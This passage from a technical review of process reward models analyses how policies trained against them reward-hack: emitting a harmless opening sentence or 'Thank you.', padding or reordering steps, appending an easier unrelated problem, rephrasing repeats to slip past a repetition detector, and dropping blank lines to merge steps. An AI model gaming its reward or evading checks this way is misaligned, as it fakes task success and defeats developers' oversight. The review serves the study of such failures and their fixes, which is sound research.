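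Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of verifier errors in *Checking the Checkers*. They use the Qwen run as a warning about robustness tests on fixed outputs, because a PRM that had resisted the gradient search was still exploited in training. The two results are consistent because the policy exploited the PRM without writing any wrong steps.

### Do stronger policies do the same?

The AIME runs are close to a worst case because the policy could solve almost none of the problems. Nearly every group of outputs that GRPO compared contained only wrong answers, so the PRM's scores could only determine which wrong answer to reinforce. A developer would normally choose problems that the policy sometimes solves, so that correct solutions also earn reward.

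But policies that start out competent can collapse too. Gupta and Joshi list a run in which a policy with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 71.11% to 31.16% on GSM8K when trained on a PRM's score. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same final figure for a policy of that size trained against the Qwen PRM, so this is probably the same run.

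Agrawal and colleagues blame the PRM's tendency to approve wrong steps. On PRMBench, a benchmark of step errors, the Qwen PRM approved 69% of the wrong steps. Retraining it on pairs of right and wrong steps lowered that figure to 47%. A new policy trained against the retrained PRM reached 42.53% on GSM8K, 11 points higher than the policy trained against the original. But if both policies started at 71%, the new one still lost about 28 points during training. On two harder sets of problems, it did slightly worse than the earlier policy.

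A larger policy and a PRM that reasons in writing don't rule out exploitation either. *ScalePRM*, whose good results an earlier section described, also found that in some runs a policy based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. The PRM scored the whole response and gave it 1.0, while accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell to near zero. The PRM had no rules about response format, and a rule against extra problems would presumably have blocked this trick. A rule requiring a final answer would have blocked the empty opening sentence. No format rule would have stopped the policy that wrote elaborate wrong solutions, because those looked like proper answers.

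*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a problem similar to the empty sentence in video editing, where an AI agent earns part of its reward from a judge that scores each turn. Late in training, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. As with the empty sentence, each action was of a kind that deserved a good score. When the researchers phased out the process reward between updates 20 and 30, the agent scored 0.568 on the first three types of task, about the same as an agent trained on outcomes alone (0.559). Using the step scores early in training therefore did little harm but also brought little benefit.

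All the mathematics runs here that name their policy used a Qwen model. This is typical of the field, since Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of 46 studies that train a policy use one. They also cite experiments in which a Llama policy resisted learning to cheat under conditions where Qwen policies of similar size learned to do so, so these collapses may happen at a different speed in other model families.

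### How much of the gain was style?

The policy trained against Skywork got much higher scores without getting more answers right. To find out how much of the increase came from the way it wrote, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to AIME 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics, then scored them again.

| Solutions | Mean Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
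| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the PRM score by 0.395. Rewording that left the mathematics unchanged removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. The paper attributes this part to style, because a PRM that rewarded only the mathematics would have given the same score after the rewording.

The 43% probably overestimates how much style contributes. Training selects text for its high score, so almost any change to the finished text will lower that score. The fall of 0.169 combines this effect with the loss of particular stylistic features. Rewording solutions that were written without this training but happened to score about 0.64 would have helped to separate the two.

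The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording, but it didn't produce right answers either. If we take this split at face value, the policy learned more from content that Skywork overrated, such as wrong steps that resemble right ones, than from style.

### Are PRMs "fluency detectors"?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs act as fluency detectors and do not verify reasoning, but their own editing test is the best evidence that this is too strong. They altered the numbers in a question and left the solution unchanged, so a fluency detector would have returned the same score. The Qwen PRM's score fell by 0.85 and Skywork's by 0.45, which means that both compare the solution with the question.

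The empty sentence doesn't fit the description well either. It is fluent, but so is the rest of the policy's writing, and the policy gained reward by dropping the mathematics, not by writing it more smoothly. The description fits the small Skywork model best, since strings of connecting words tripled the scores it gave.

Still, the PRMs miss a great many errors. Agrawal and colleagues give the following figures for PRMBench.

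| Judge | Right steps approved | Wrong steps approved |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 96% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95% | 69% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 42% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52% | 26% |

The Qwen PRM approves 69% of the wrong steps in PRMBench but reacts strongly to an altered number, probably because the errors differ. A solution that divides 100 dollars when the question mentions 60 openly contradicts the question, and the contradiction carries into every later step. PRMBench is meant to test subtler errors. It also covers simplicity, so some of the steps it counts as bad may be unnecessary rather than false. ThinkPRM and GenPRM, which write out their reasoning before they judge, approve fewer wrong steps, but GenPRM also rejects almost half of the right ones.

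An earlier paper by Tiwari and colleagues, which used the same eight edits, concluded more cautiously that PRMs can overlook logical errors when a solution keeps a fluent structure. The evidence supports this more cautious conclusion. PRMs catch obvious contradictions but miss many subtler mistakes, which are enough for a policy to exploit during training.

### Does a reward model need to see the question?

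Deleting the question lowered the Qwen PRM's score by only 0.07. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported a similar result. Deleting the question changed the small Skywork PRM's scores less than swapping in another problem's question did, and altering the question's numbers changed them most. The paper concluded that reward models' scores depend on whether a solution is consistent and only a little on whether it solves the problem.

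A reward model might judge solutions accurately without seeing the question, because solutions usually repeat the facts they use. Anyone who reads "Brad gets x and Jeff 4x, so 5x = 100" can reconstruct the problem and check the algebra. But the 400-dollar solution from the first section is also internally consistent, although it misreads the question, so a reward model that relies on internal consistency will miss this kind of error.

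Xu and colleagues also measured how the changes affect best-of-n. They tested the Skywork PRMs on a strong mathematics policy with 16 samples per problem, and two reward models from the RLHFlow project on a weak general policy with 8. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward model | Single answer | Best-of-n, full input | Question deleted | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
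| Skywork PRM, 1.5 billion | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork PRM, 7 billion | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| RLHFlow ORM | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| RLHFlow PRM | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

We can't learn much about the effect of deleting the question from the top two rows, because selection adds only 2 or 3 points there. In the bottom two rows, where selection adds more, deleting the question removes 29% of the ORM's gain and 23% of the PRM's. That is a moderate loss, larger than the paper's phrase "minimal impact" suggests.

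Swapping in a different question removed all of the gain for both RLHFlow models and most of it for the larger Skywork PRM. These reward models use the question when they have one, and a wrong question reduces the gain more than leaving the question out. The ORM and the PRM behaved alike, so this reliance on consistency doesn't seem to come from scoring individual steps.

Both studies found that altering numbers moves scores more than substituting a completely different question. This is odd, since a solution about dog walkers is a worse answer to the Jeff and Brad problem than a solution with one wrong amount. Perhaps a reward model judges the solution alone when it can't connect it to the question, whereas in a near match it can detect a specific mismatched number, though neither study tests this.

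### Padding and reordering

A policy could also change how it arranges its steps. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested this on 4,687 solutions by a Llama model, about half of which contained an error that they had the same model plant near the middle. They made three changes that leave the final answer alone:

- inserting steps that restate the progress so far
- moving steps that don't depend on each other
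- starting steps with words such as "Clearly" or "By definition"

They averaged the step scores, then measured how far the correlation between score and correctness falls and the share of solutions whose score rises by more than a tenth.

| Judge | Correlation before | Fall, padding | Fall, reordering | Scores raised, padding | Scores raised, reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
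| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted as a critic | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | – | – |

The RLHFlow model looks robust mainly because its scores had little to do with correctness even before the changes. The changes also hardly affected the critic, an ordinary language model instructed to review the solution, although it started out less accurate than four of the five PRMs.

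Words that signal confidence lowered the correlation by 0.02 at most. Sounding confident gained almost no reward, which agrees with the rewording results in *Reward Under Attack* and is further evidence against the fluency description.

Tiwari and colleagues found that wordier steps left the Qwen PRM's score unchanged, while Shihab and colleagues raised nearly half of its scores by padding. These results seem to conflict, but lengthening a step is a different edit from adding steps. Extra steps can dilute a bad step's score when step scores are averaged, but not when the minimum is used. The content of the added text also matters. With Math-Shepherd, neutral filler lowered the correlation by 0.012, compared with 0.128 for restatements.

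Some of these figures overstate the danger. The threshold is a tenth of the original score, so a wrong solution that goes from 0.10 to 0.12 counts as inflated even though it would never win a comparison. Reordering also sometimes damages a solution. Annotators checked 500 edited solutions and rejected 11% of the reordered ones, usually because the new order broke a dependency. They didn't check most of the other edited solutions, so some of the score changes after reordering may be justified.

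The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites studies in which policies trained on mathematics gained reward without becoming more accurate, either by padding their solutions with many correct but unnecessary steps or by writing extremely few steps.

### Which PRM is the weak one?

Across the studies, changing only the wording has little effect on scores, while a mismatch in numbers has a large one. The results differ on which PRM is easiest to exploit. The gradient search worked on the small Skywork model and failed on Qwen. In training, the policy reached the maximum reward against Qwen and somewhat less against Skywork. In *EST-PRM*, padding raised Qwen's scores four times as often as Skywork's, while reordering affected Skywork more.

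Part of the disagreement arises because the studies use the same name for different models. "Skywork" refers to a model with 1.5 billion parameters in some results, 7 billion in others, and a version listed as having 8 billion in *EST-PRM*. The studies also turn step scores into a solution score in different ways. Xu and colleagues use the last step's score, Shihab and colleagues use the average, and Tiwari and colleagues use the minimum for Qwen. Ranking PRMs by robustness would require using the same model versions and scoring method throughout, and none of these papers does so for more than one kind of attack.

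Tiwari and colleagues suggest that combining PRMs should help if they have different weaknesses. The one test of a combination here had modest results. Shihab and colleagues flagged solutions when the lower of Math-Shepherd's score and the critic's was suspiciously high. This caught 19% of padded solutions and 34% of reordered ones, with false alarms on 5–6% of untouched solutions. Looking for unusual scores caught none of the edited solutions, because they scored within the normal range. A laboratory that monitors only the distribution of its PRM's scores could therefore miss this kind of exploitation.

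### What the answer check adds, and what it can't see

Monitoring the gap between reward and accuracy in the Qwen run would have revealed a problem within 100 steps. A second PRM used as the gold standard could also have scored the opening sentence highly, but the answer check rejects it because it contains no answer.

But the answer check can't locate the wrong step. The accuracy of the policy trained against Skywork would be near zero whether it had learned to write seven sound steps and a wrong eighth, or eight steps of nonsense. The check also can't show how much of the gain that survived rewording was real progress on parts of the problem. Identifying the faulty steps requires step labels from people or errors planted at a known place, which is how Shihab and colleagues built their wrong solutions. The answer check also passes right answers with invalid reasoning, which *Curing Miracle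 Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2026) links to policies that recall the answer instead of deriving it.

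## Does the way step scores are combined decide how they are exploited?

Tiwari and colleagues set a solution's reward to the score of its worst step, so their policy learned to write just one harmless opening sentence. If they had added the step scores instead, a single sentence would have received almost no reward, and training would have favored writing as many steps as possible.

### Five rules applied to the same scores

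The table applies five combination rules to invented scores between 0 and 1.

| Solution | Sum | Mean | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three good steps at 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ten mediocre steps at 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A wrong step at 0.1, then 20 harmless ones at 0.95 | 19.1 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| One harmless sentence at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

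Summing step scores ranks ten mediocre steps above three good ones, because every step with a positive score raises the total. Mediocre padding doesn't raise the mean, but enough harmless steps can dilute the effect of a wrong one. The last step's score is useful only if the PRM bases it on all the earlier steps as well.

The wrong step lowers both the product and the minimum of the step scores. The product also penalizes length, since 30 steps scored 0.98 each multiply to 0.55, while three steps scored 0.9 each multiply to 0.73. The minimum penalizes length more mildly. Longer solutions tend to have a lower minimum because each extra step is another chance of a low score.

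The sum ranks the harmless sentence last, and the other four rules rank it first. A developer who switches from the sum to the minimum to stop padding therefore rewards the policy for writing too little.

Every rule also discards information. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that once separate rewards for correctness, format and length are combined into one number, training can't distinguish outputs with the same total. Step scores have the same problem. Under the minimum rule, a solution with one mediocre step scores no higher than a solution with ten such steps.

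### What happens when training adds the scores

Reinforcement learning algorithms normally add rewards. The credit for a step, called its return, is its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps:

$$G_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for step $i$, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count less. Feeding PRM scores into a standard algorithm therefore applies the sum rule by default.

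Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, using PPO to train a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. Every run rewarded the policy based on the answer checker's result, and most runs added a learned reward.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Checker only | 30.6% |
| Checker and ORM | 30.6% |
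| Checker and PRM | 11.2% after one epoch |
| Checker and normalized PRM | 29.7% after two epochs, 12.4% after five |
| Checker and PRM with Clip | 30.3% |
| Checker and PRM with Delta | 30.7% |
| Checker and PRM with both | 31.4% |

The ORM added nothing, presumably because it only predicts the result that the checker already provides. The PRM ruined the policy. In one example, the policy answered a question about a number sequence with steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, followed by single words and an emoji. Those later steps scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but the step scores were summed, so each one still raised the solution's return, which reached 146 when a right answer was worth 5.

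Clip, one of their two fixes, removes the benefit of extra steps by making every reward zero or negative:

$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

where $s_k$ is the PRM's score for step $k$ and $\eta$ is a threshold. With $\eta = 0.9$, the ten mediocre steps in the first table get −3.0 in total and the three good ones get 0. But the harmless sentence also gets 0, so only the checker's reward separates it from a good solution.

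Delta, the other fix, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the checker's reward. If the steps before the last one score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the rewards for all four steps, leaving out the checker's reward, are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. The rewards from any step onward add up to that step's own score, so later padding can't increase the credit for earlier steps.

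Gao, Xu and colleagues also examined two familiar remedies, dividing the reward by the number of steps and subtracting a constant for each step. When they repeated the last sentence of a correct solution often enough, the repetitive version scored higher than the original under both remedies.

Clip and Delta made the PRM safe to add, but it contributed little. Across six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding the PRM with both methods changed MATH accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 percentage points compared with using the checker alone. When the models sampled their answers instead of always choosing the most likely token, the gain was 0.4 to 1.8 points.

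### Training on the minimum

Researchers often rerank solutions by their lowest step score and then train on the sum. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame this mismatch for much of the exploitation of PRMs. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps, the return is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

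Steps up to and including the worst one share its score, and later steps get nothing. To avoid rewriting the training code, they rescale the scores first:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_{j} \exp(-r_j/T)}\, r_i$$

When the temperature $T$ is close to 0, the worst step keeps its full score and the others shrink to almost zero, so the usual sum is approximately the lowest step score. The experiments used $T = 0.1$.

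One of their training examples shows the difference between the sum and the minimum. A solution had three planning steps and then six calculation steps, and it went wrong partway through the calculation. Their PRM can give negative scores, and it gave them to the incorrect steps. Under the sum, the planning steps got credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and all six calculation steps got negative credit. Training on such examples teaches a policy to plan and never calculate. Under the minimum, all nine steps got negative credit, with the largest penalty on the first incorrect step.

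In their experiments, training on the sum of step scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, benchmark accuracy had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. The collapse happened even in a run where some problems also had checker rewards. It probably came so early because the model already wrote planning steps and did not need to learn a new behavior.

Training on the minimum was stable for more than 200 steps. Cheng and colleagues compared three kinds of reward on about 8,000 MATH problems: the PRM alone, the checker alone, and the PRM on every problem with the checker on a random tenth. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

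| Starting policy | Before training | PRM only | Checker only | PRM, checker on a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The PRM alone did about as well as the checker alone, and runs that used the PRM reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% as many training steps. Adding checker rewards on a tenth of the problems gave the best average for all three policies.

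The 53.3% average depends heavily on one small test, however. The policy with that average got 82.5% on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, while the PRM-only and checker-only policies each got 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks it averaged about 46%, less than a point above either of the other two. For the other two base models, the mixed reward still beat the PRM alone by about 2.5 points without AMC23. But the PRM-only scores for Qwen2.5-7B are the same on every benchmark as scores the appendix lists for a mixed run, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

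The minimum has also done better than the mean outside mathematics. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) trained policies on medical exam questions with PRM scores. With the mean, the reward approached 1.0 while accuracy ended 0.9 points below the untrained model's. With the minimum, accuracy rose and stayed above the untrained model's.

### The exploits that remained

Using the minimum step score delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. In the PRM-only run that Cheng and colleagues plot, the checker suddenly began marking more answers wrong at step 270, while the PRM's reward rose. The policy had started answering mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Every PRM-only run eventually ended this way.

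Cheng and colleagues point out that their PRM scores each step without access to later steps, so its score for a polite opening can't reflect that nothing follows. They suggest that a generative PRM might avoid the problem, since it can process the whole response before scoring it.

Another exploit came from the baseline, the average that the algorithm subtracts from each reward. One version subtracted an average step reward once for every step, so solutions with more steps lost more reward. Because the software started a new step at each blank line, the policy stopped writing blank lines, and the PRM received each long solution as a single step. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by subtracting the baseline per token, scaled to the maximum response length. A later section describes a similar collapse to one step under PRMs trained without step labels.

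The checker rewards prevented the empty answers. Only about 800 of the 8,000 problems had these rewards, but the same policy answers all of the problems, so training it away from "Thank you." on those 800 makes that answer less common on the rest.

But this protection depends on the weight given to each reward. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards in a mixed run, the policy began to produce long, highly repetitive responses that the checker still marked as correct, and training collapsed four steps later, at step 365. Giving such responses no reward hardly helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that the repetition detector missed.

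### Adding the checker's verdict or multiplying by it

When a developer adds step rewards to the checker's verdict, a large enough process reward can outweigh a wrong answer. The developer can instead give the process reward only when the outcome is right. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes Posterior-GRPO, which does this for code by making the process reward depend on the result of running the program. An empty answer then gets no reward, however well its steps score. However, good steps in a failed attempt also get no reward, and crediting them was one of the main reasons to use a PRM.

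*SCOPE-RL* (2026) computes its process reward by multiplying a score for useful steps by penalties for flawed or redundant ones and by a factor that favors brevity. If these terms were added instead, a solution could make up for poor quality by being short. Each penalty has a floor so that one kind of flaw can't reduce the whole reward to zero. Shortening a solution increases the reward only if the useful steps remain.

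Developers can also phase out the process reward, as *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* did in its video-editing experiment. The paper suggests that gathering evidence helped the agent early in training but later used up its limited turns. If so, a fixed weight that works at the start of training can be wrong by the end.

### Why DeepSeek dropped PRMs

The best-known argument against training on step scores comes from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model trained on mathematics and code with rule-based rewards, lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

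- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right. Labels from models may be poor, and people can't label enough steps.
- A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

Only the last reason concerns exploitation, and a better combination rule wouldn't help with the other two. The passage gives no measurements, and it says these failures don't prove the approach can't work. It also says that PRMs are good at reranking answers and guiding search, but that their benefits in large-scale training were small compared with the resources they required.

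DeepSeek also avoided ORMs for reasoning tasks, again because it feared reward hacking. It describes language models as robust checkers when they compare an answer with a reference, but policies trained later that year by Huang and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues exploited some checkers of this kind.

DeepSeek has since returned to learned judges for work that rules can't check, in *DeepSeekMath-V2* and *DeepSeek-V4*. Both judge an output as a whole, so there are no step scores to add up.

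*ScalePRM*, by researchers at Amazon and the University of California, Los Angeles, is more favorable to PRMs, but its best runs didn't combine step scores either. Its PRM judges the steps and then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. In those runs, the reward was only this verdict, as long as the response followed the format rules.

They also tried a reward that depends partly on the fraction of steps the PRM approves. If the PRM approves $k$ of $n$ steps and gives the verdict $y$, the reward is $0.4\,k/n + 0.6\,y$. A solution with four approved steps out of five gets 0.32 from the first term, and adding 15 trivial steps that the PRM approves raises this to 0.38. Using only the verdict as the reward removes the incentive to add such steps. But the verdict can be wrong, as when a policy in the same project appended an easier problem and solved that instead.

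### Tying step rewards to the final answer

If step scores had to add up to the probability of a right answer, padding would have no value of its own. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, built a reward model on this idea, called conditional reward modeling (CRM). For each step, it estimates $h(t)$, the probability that the solution goes wrong at step $t$, given that it was right until then. The probability that the whole solution of $T$ steps is right is then

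$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h(t))$$

and each step's reward is $\log(1 - h(t))$. These rewards add up to $\log S(T)$. During training, the model learns to raise $S(T)$ for solutions with a right final answer, and to lower it for the others while identifying the step where they went wrong.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these rewards without a checker. They also swapped the scores and the rule separately, so this is the most direct test of whether the rule matters. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and what happened to the responses.

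| Step scores | Added as they are | Added as logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9%, long and repetitive | 35.3%, very short |
| CRM | 36.8%, very short | 48.5%, stable |

Taking logarithms of an ordinary PRM's scores changed the exploit from repetition to extreme brevity, as we'd expect, because logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative and each extra step lowers the total. CRM's scores also failed when the algorithm added them without taking logarithms, so neither the logarithms nor CRM's scores were enough alone. The two results with very short responses need some caution because their accuracies are identical on four of the six benchmarks. Responses also shrank when CRM's positive scores were added, which is odd because that should favor more steps.

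The formula doesn't prevent the policy from collapsing to the harmless sentence. If CRM scored that sentence at 0.99, its reward would be −0.01, which is higher than the −0.32 for three good steps scored at 0.9 each. The policy didn't collapse this way, which may be because CRM learned to give such responses lower scores, or because the run ended before the policy found the exploit.

Zhang and colleagues justify their step rewards with a reward-shaping theorem, which guarantees that adding them to an original reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But without a checker, the original reward is zero, and the policy maximizes CRM's estimate of how likely the solution is to be right. If CRM overrates a wrong solution, the theorem doesn't prevent training from favoring it.

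A policy trained on the checker alone averaged 43.7%, and one trained on both CRM and the checker averaged 49.6%. CRM's lead over the checker comes mostly from small competition sets. On the three larger benchmarks, the lead is about 1.4 points. In the same comparison, PURE with checker rewards got 70.0% on AMC23, which suggests its earlier 82.5% was partly luck.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related weakness in implicit PRMs, which learn step scores only from whether the final answer was right. Training constrains the total of the step scores but not how it is divided among the steps, so a total of 3 could be 1 + 1 + 1 or 3 + 0 + 0. The paper's model instead learns to predict success from every unfinished solution, and a step's credit is how much it changes the score used to make that prediction. In principle, padding and harmless opening sentences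 earn about zero, while a step that makes progress earns more.

A policy with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 16.3% accuracy, compared to 14.0% with an earlier kind of implicit reward model. But Gao, Chen and colleagues kept the checker's reward for the whole answer, so their results don't show whether the step rewards would resist exploitation without it.

### Does a better rule cure exploitation or move it?

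The rule for combining step scores largely decides whether a policy gains by writing too much or too little. Summing positive scores led to padding in Gao, Xu and colleagues' runs, while taking the minimum score led to empty answers in the runs by Cheng and colleagues. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar problem in a model trained to write critiques like those of human reviewers. When the reward measured how many of the reviewers' points a critique covered, the model wrote too many points. When the reward also penalized irrelevant points, the model repeated identical points after longer training.

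A better rule for combining step scores can remove the gain from padding, dilution or omission, but it can't correct a step score that is too high. Suppose every step of a wrong solution scores 0.99, as could happen with the elaborate solutions that fooled the small Skywork PRM. The mean, product, minimum and last step would all give it a higher score than a solution with three good steps at 0.9 each, and so would the sum if the wrong solution had at least three steps. Preventing this requires a more accurate PRM or some use of the right answer.

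Delaying the collapse still helps, because a developer can stop training before it happens. PURE had about 270 useful training steps, compared with 25 for the sum. Cheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, which they could identify because their benchmarks had reference answers. Without reference answers, a developer would see only the rising reward and would need another way to tell when to stop.

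## How does the source of step labels shape a process reward model's errors?

Overly high step scores can often be traced to the training labels. These may come from people, sampled continuations of the solution, another model's verdict, or the final answer alone, and "good step" means something different in each case. A policy trained against the Qwen PRM ended up answering every problem with the same harmless opening sentence, so it helps to compare how that sentence would be labeled under each method.

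### Human marks

Lightman and colleagues released their human labels as the PRM800K dataset, which researchers still use to train PRMs. Labelers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contains only calculations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same standard and also makes progress toward the solution. Every other step is negative. Labelers had the correct final answer but no worked solution. Seeing a worked solution might have biased them toward one route.

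Under these rules the opening sentence is neutral. But a PRM usually gives each step a single probability of being good, so its developer must count neutral steps as either good or bad. Lightman and colleagues got their best reranking results by counting them as good. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did the same when they trained a PRM on the data. A PRM trained this way doesn't learn to distinguish steps that help from steps that merely do no harm.

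Neutral steps had already caused trouble during data collection. At first, labelers built solutions one step at a time, marking several candidate steps and continuing from a positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress. Lightman and colleagues dropped this procedure after collecting about 5% of the labels and had labelers mark finished solutions instead, stopping at the first negative step.

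Stopping at the first mistake saves work, but it leaves almost no labels on later steps. Labelers also judge each step only against the steps before it, so no label penalizes a solution for breaking off early. All the solutions come from one model based on GPT-4, so mistakes that other models make may be rare in the data.

### Eight continuations from one step

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labelers with sampling, a method known as Monte Carlo estimation. A language model, called the completer, finishes the solution several times from the step being labeled, and an answer checker marks the results. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if any continuation does and 0 otherwise. The paper labeled about 440,000 solutions this way, with eight continuations per step, and trained its reward model on the hard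 labels.

Both labels measure whether the completer can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is correct. The table shows invented cases.

| Step | Correct? | Continuations that succeed | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slip that the completer often repairs | no | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 |
| A sound step on a hard problem | yes | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| A sound step on a harder problem | yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
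| The harmless opening sentence, on an easy problem | yes, but empty | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |

The soft label gives the slip five times the score of the sound step on the hard problem. The hard label gives them the same score only if at least one continuation from the sound step reaches the correct answer. If the completer's true success rate from the sound step is one in eight, all eight continuations fail about a third of the time, and the step gets a 0. If its true success rate from the slip is five in eight, all eight fail only about once in 2,500 tries, so the hard label almost never marks the slip as wrong.

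Suppose a policy facing a hard problem can start with either a sound but difficult approach or an easier one that contains a mistake. Scores learned from soft labels would train it to prefer whichever approach the completer finishes more often, even if it's the one with the mistake. The policy would have little reason to avoid mistakes that it usually repairs later. The opening sentence wouldn't lower its score either, because it barely changes the completer's chances.

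Sampling more continuations makes the soft label more precise but doesn't change what it measures. For hard labels it can even hurt. If the completer recovers from a wrong step with probability $r$, the chance that $N$ continuations make the step look good is

$$1 - (1 - r)^N$$

With $r = 0.1$, this probability is 34% for four continuations and 57% for eight. Wang and colleagues marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels agreed with their marks 86% of the time with four continuations and less often with more. They attributed the decline to wrong steps that were labeled correct. With 160 steps, the standard error is almost 3 percentage points, so a small decline could be chance.

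The labels also depend on the completer. Larger completers gave better labels, and a completer that hadn't trained on the questions being labeled gave clearly worse labels. A step may therefore get a low score only because the completer does poorly on that problem.

Even so, the labels were good enough to train on. Using the resulting PRM as the reward raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when an ORM provided the reward.

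One way to correct for difficulty is to compare each step with the one before it. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) does this for a PRM that guides the writing of software tests. A step counts as good if it keeps enough of the previous step's success rate. A sound step then passes if the rate stays at 0.125, while a mistake that lowers the rate from 1 to 0.625 can fail. Human inspectors changed 46 of the 450 labels they checked, or about 10%. The true error rate may be higher, because they were correcting existing labels rather than labeling the steps from scratch.

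### Verdicts from a model or a proof tool

A language model can also judge each step directly. A positive label then means that the judge found no mistake, so the PRM learns to accept the mistakes the judge misses. The opening sentence passes because it contains no mistake.

How reliable such labels are depends on what the judge has to decide. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a PRM for answering questions with a search tool, people agreed with 84% of the judge's step labels on a sample of 50 solutions. A separate audit with a stronger model found high agreement on steps that give an answer (a kappa of 0.82), moderate agreement on search steps (0.52) and almost none on reasoning steps (0.12). The paper attributes the last figure to the subjectivity of deciding whether reasoning adds anything new and useful. That figure is rough, since reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, but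 a PRM needs this judgment to tell an empty step from a helpful one.

Formal tools give stricter labels. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) turns the steps of logic problems into separate inferences and checks each one with Z3, an automatic theorem prover. It also translates GSM8K-level word problems into the language of Isabelle, a proof assistant. A step that passes follows logically from its premises, but the translation from ordinary language can introduce errors, and a valid step may not help solve the problem.

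### Which labels help a PRM find the first mistake?

To test whether a PRM can locate errors, Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench from 3,400 solutions by 12 language models. The PRM must identify the first wrong step in each solution or report that there is none. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics, who could consult reference solutions, determined the correct answers. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three of five annotators agreed.

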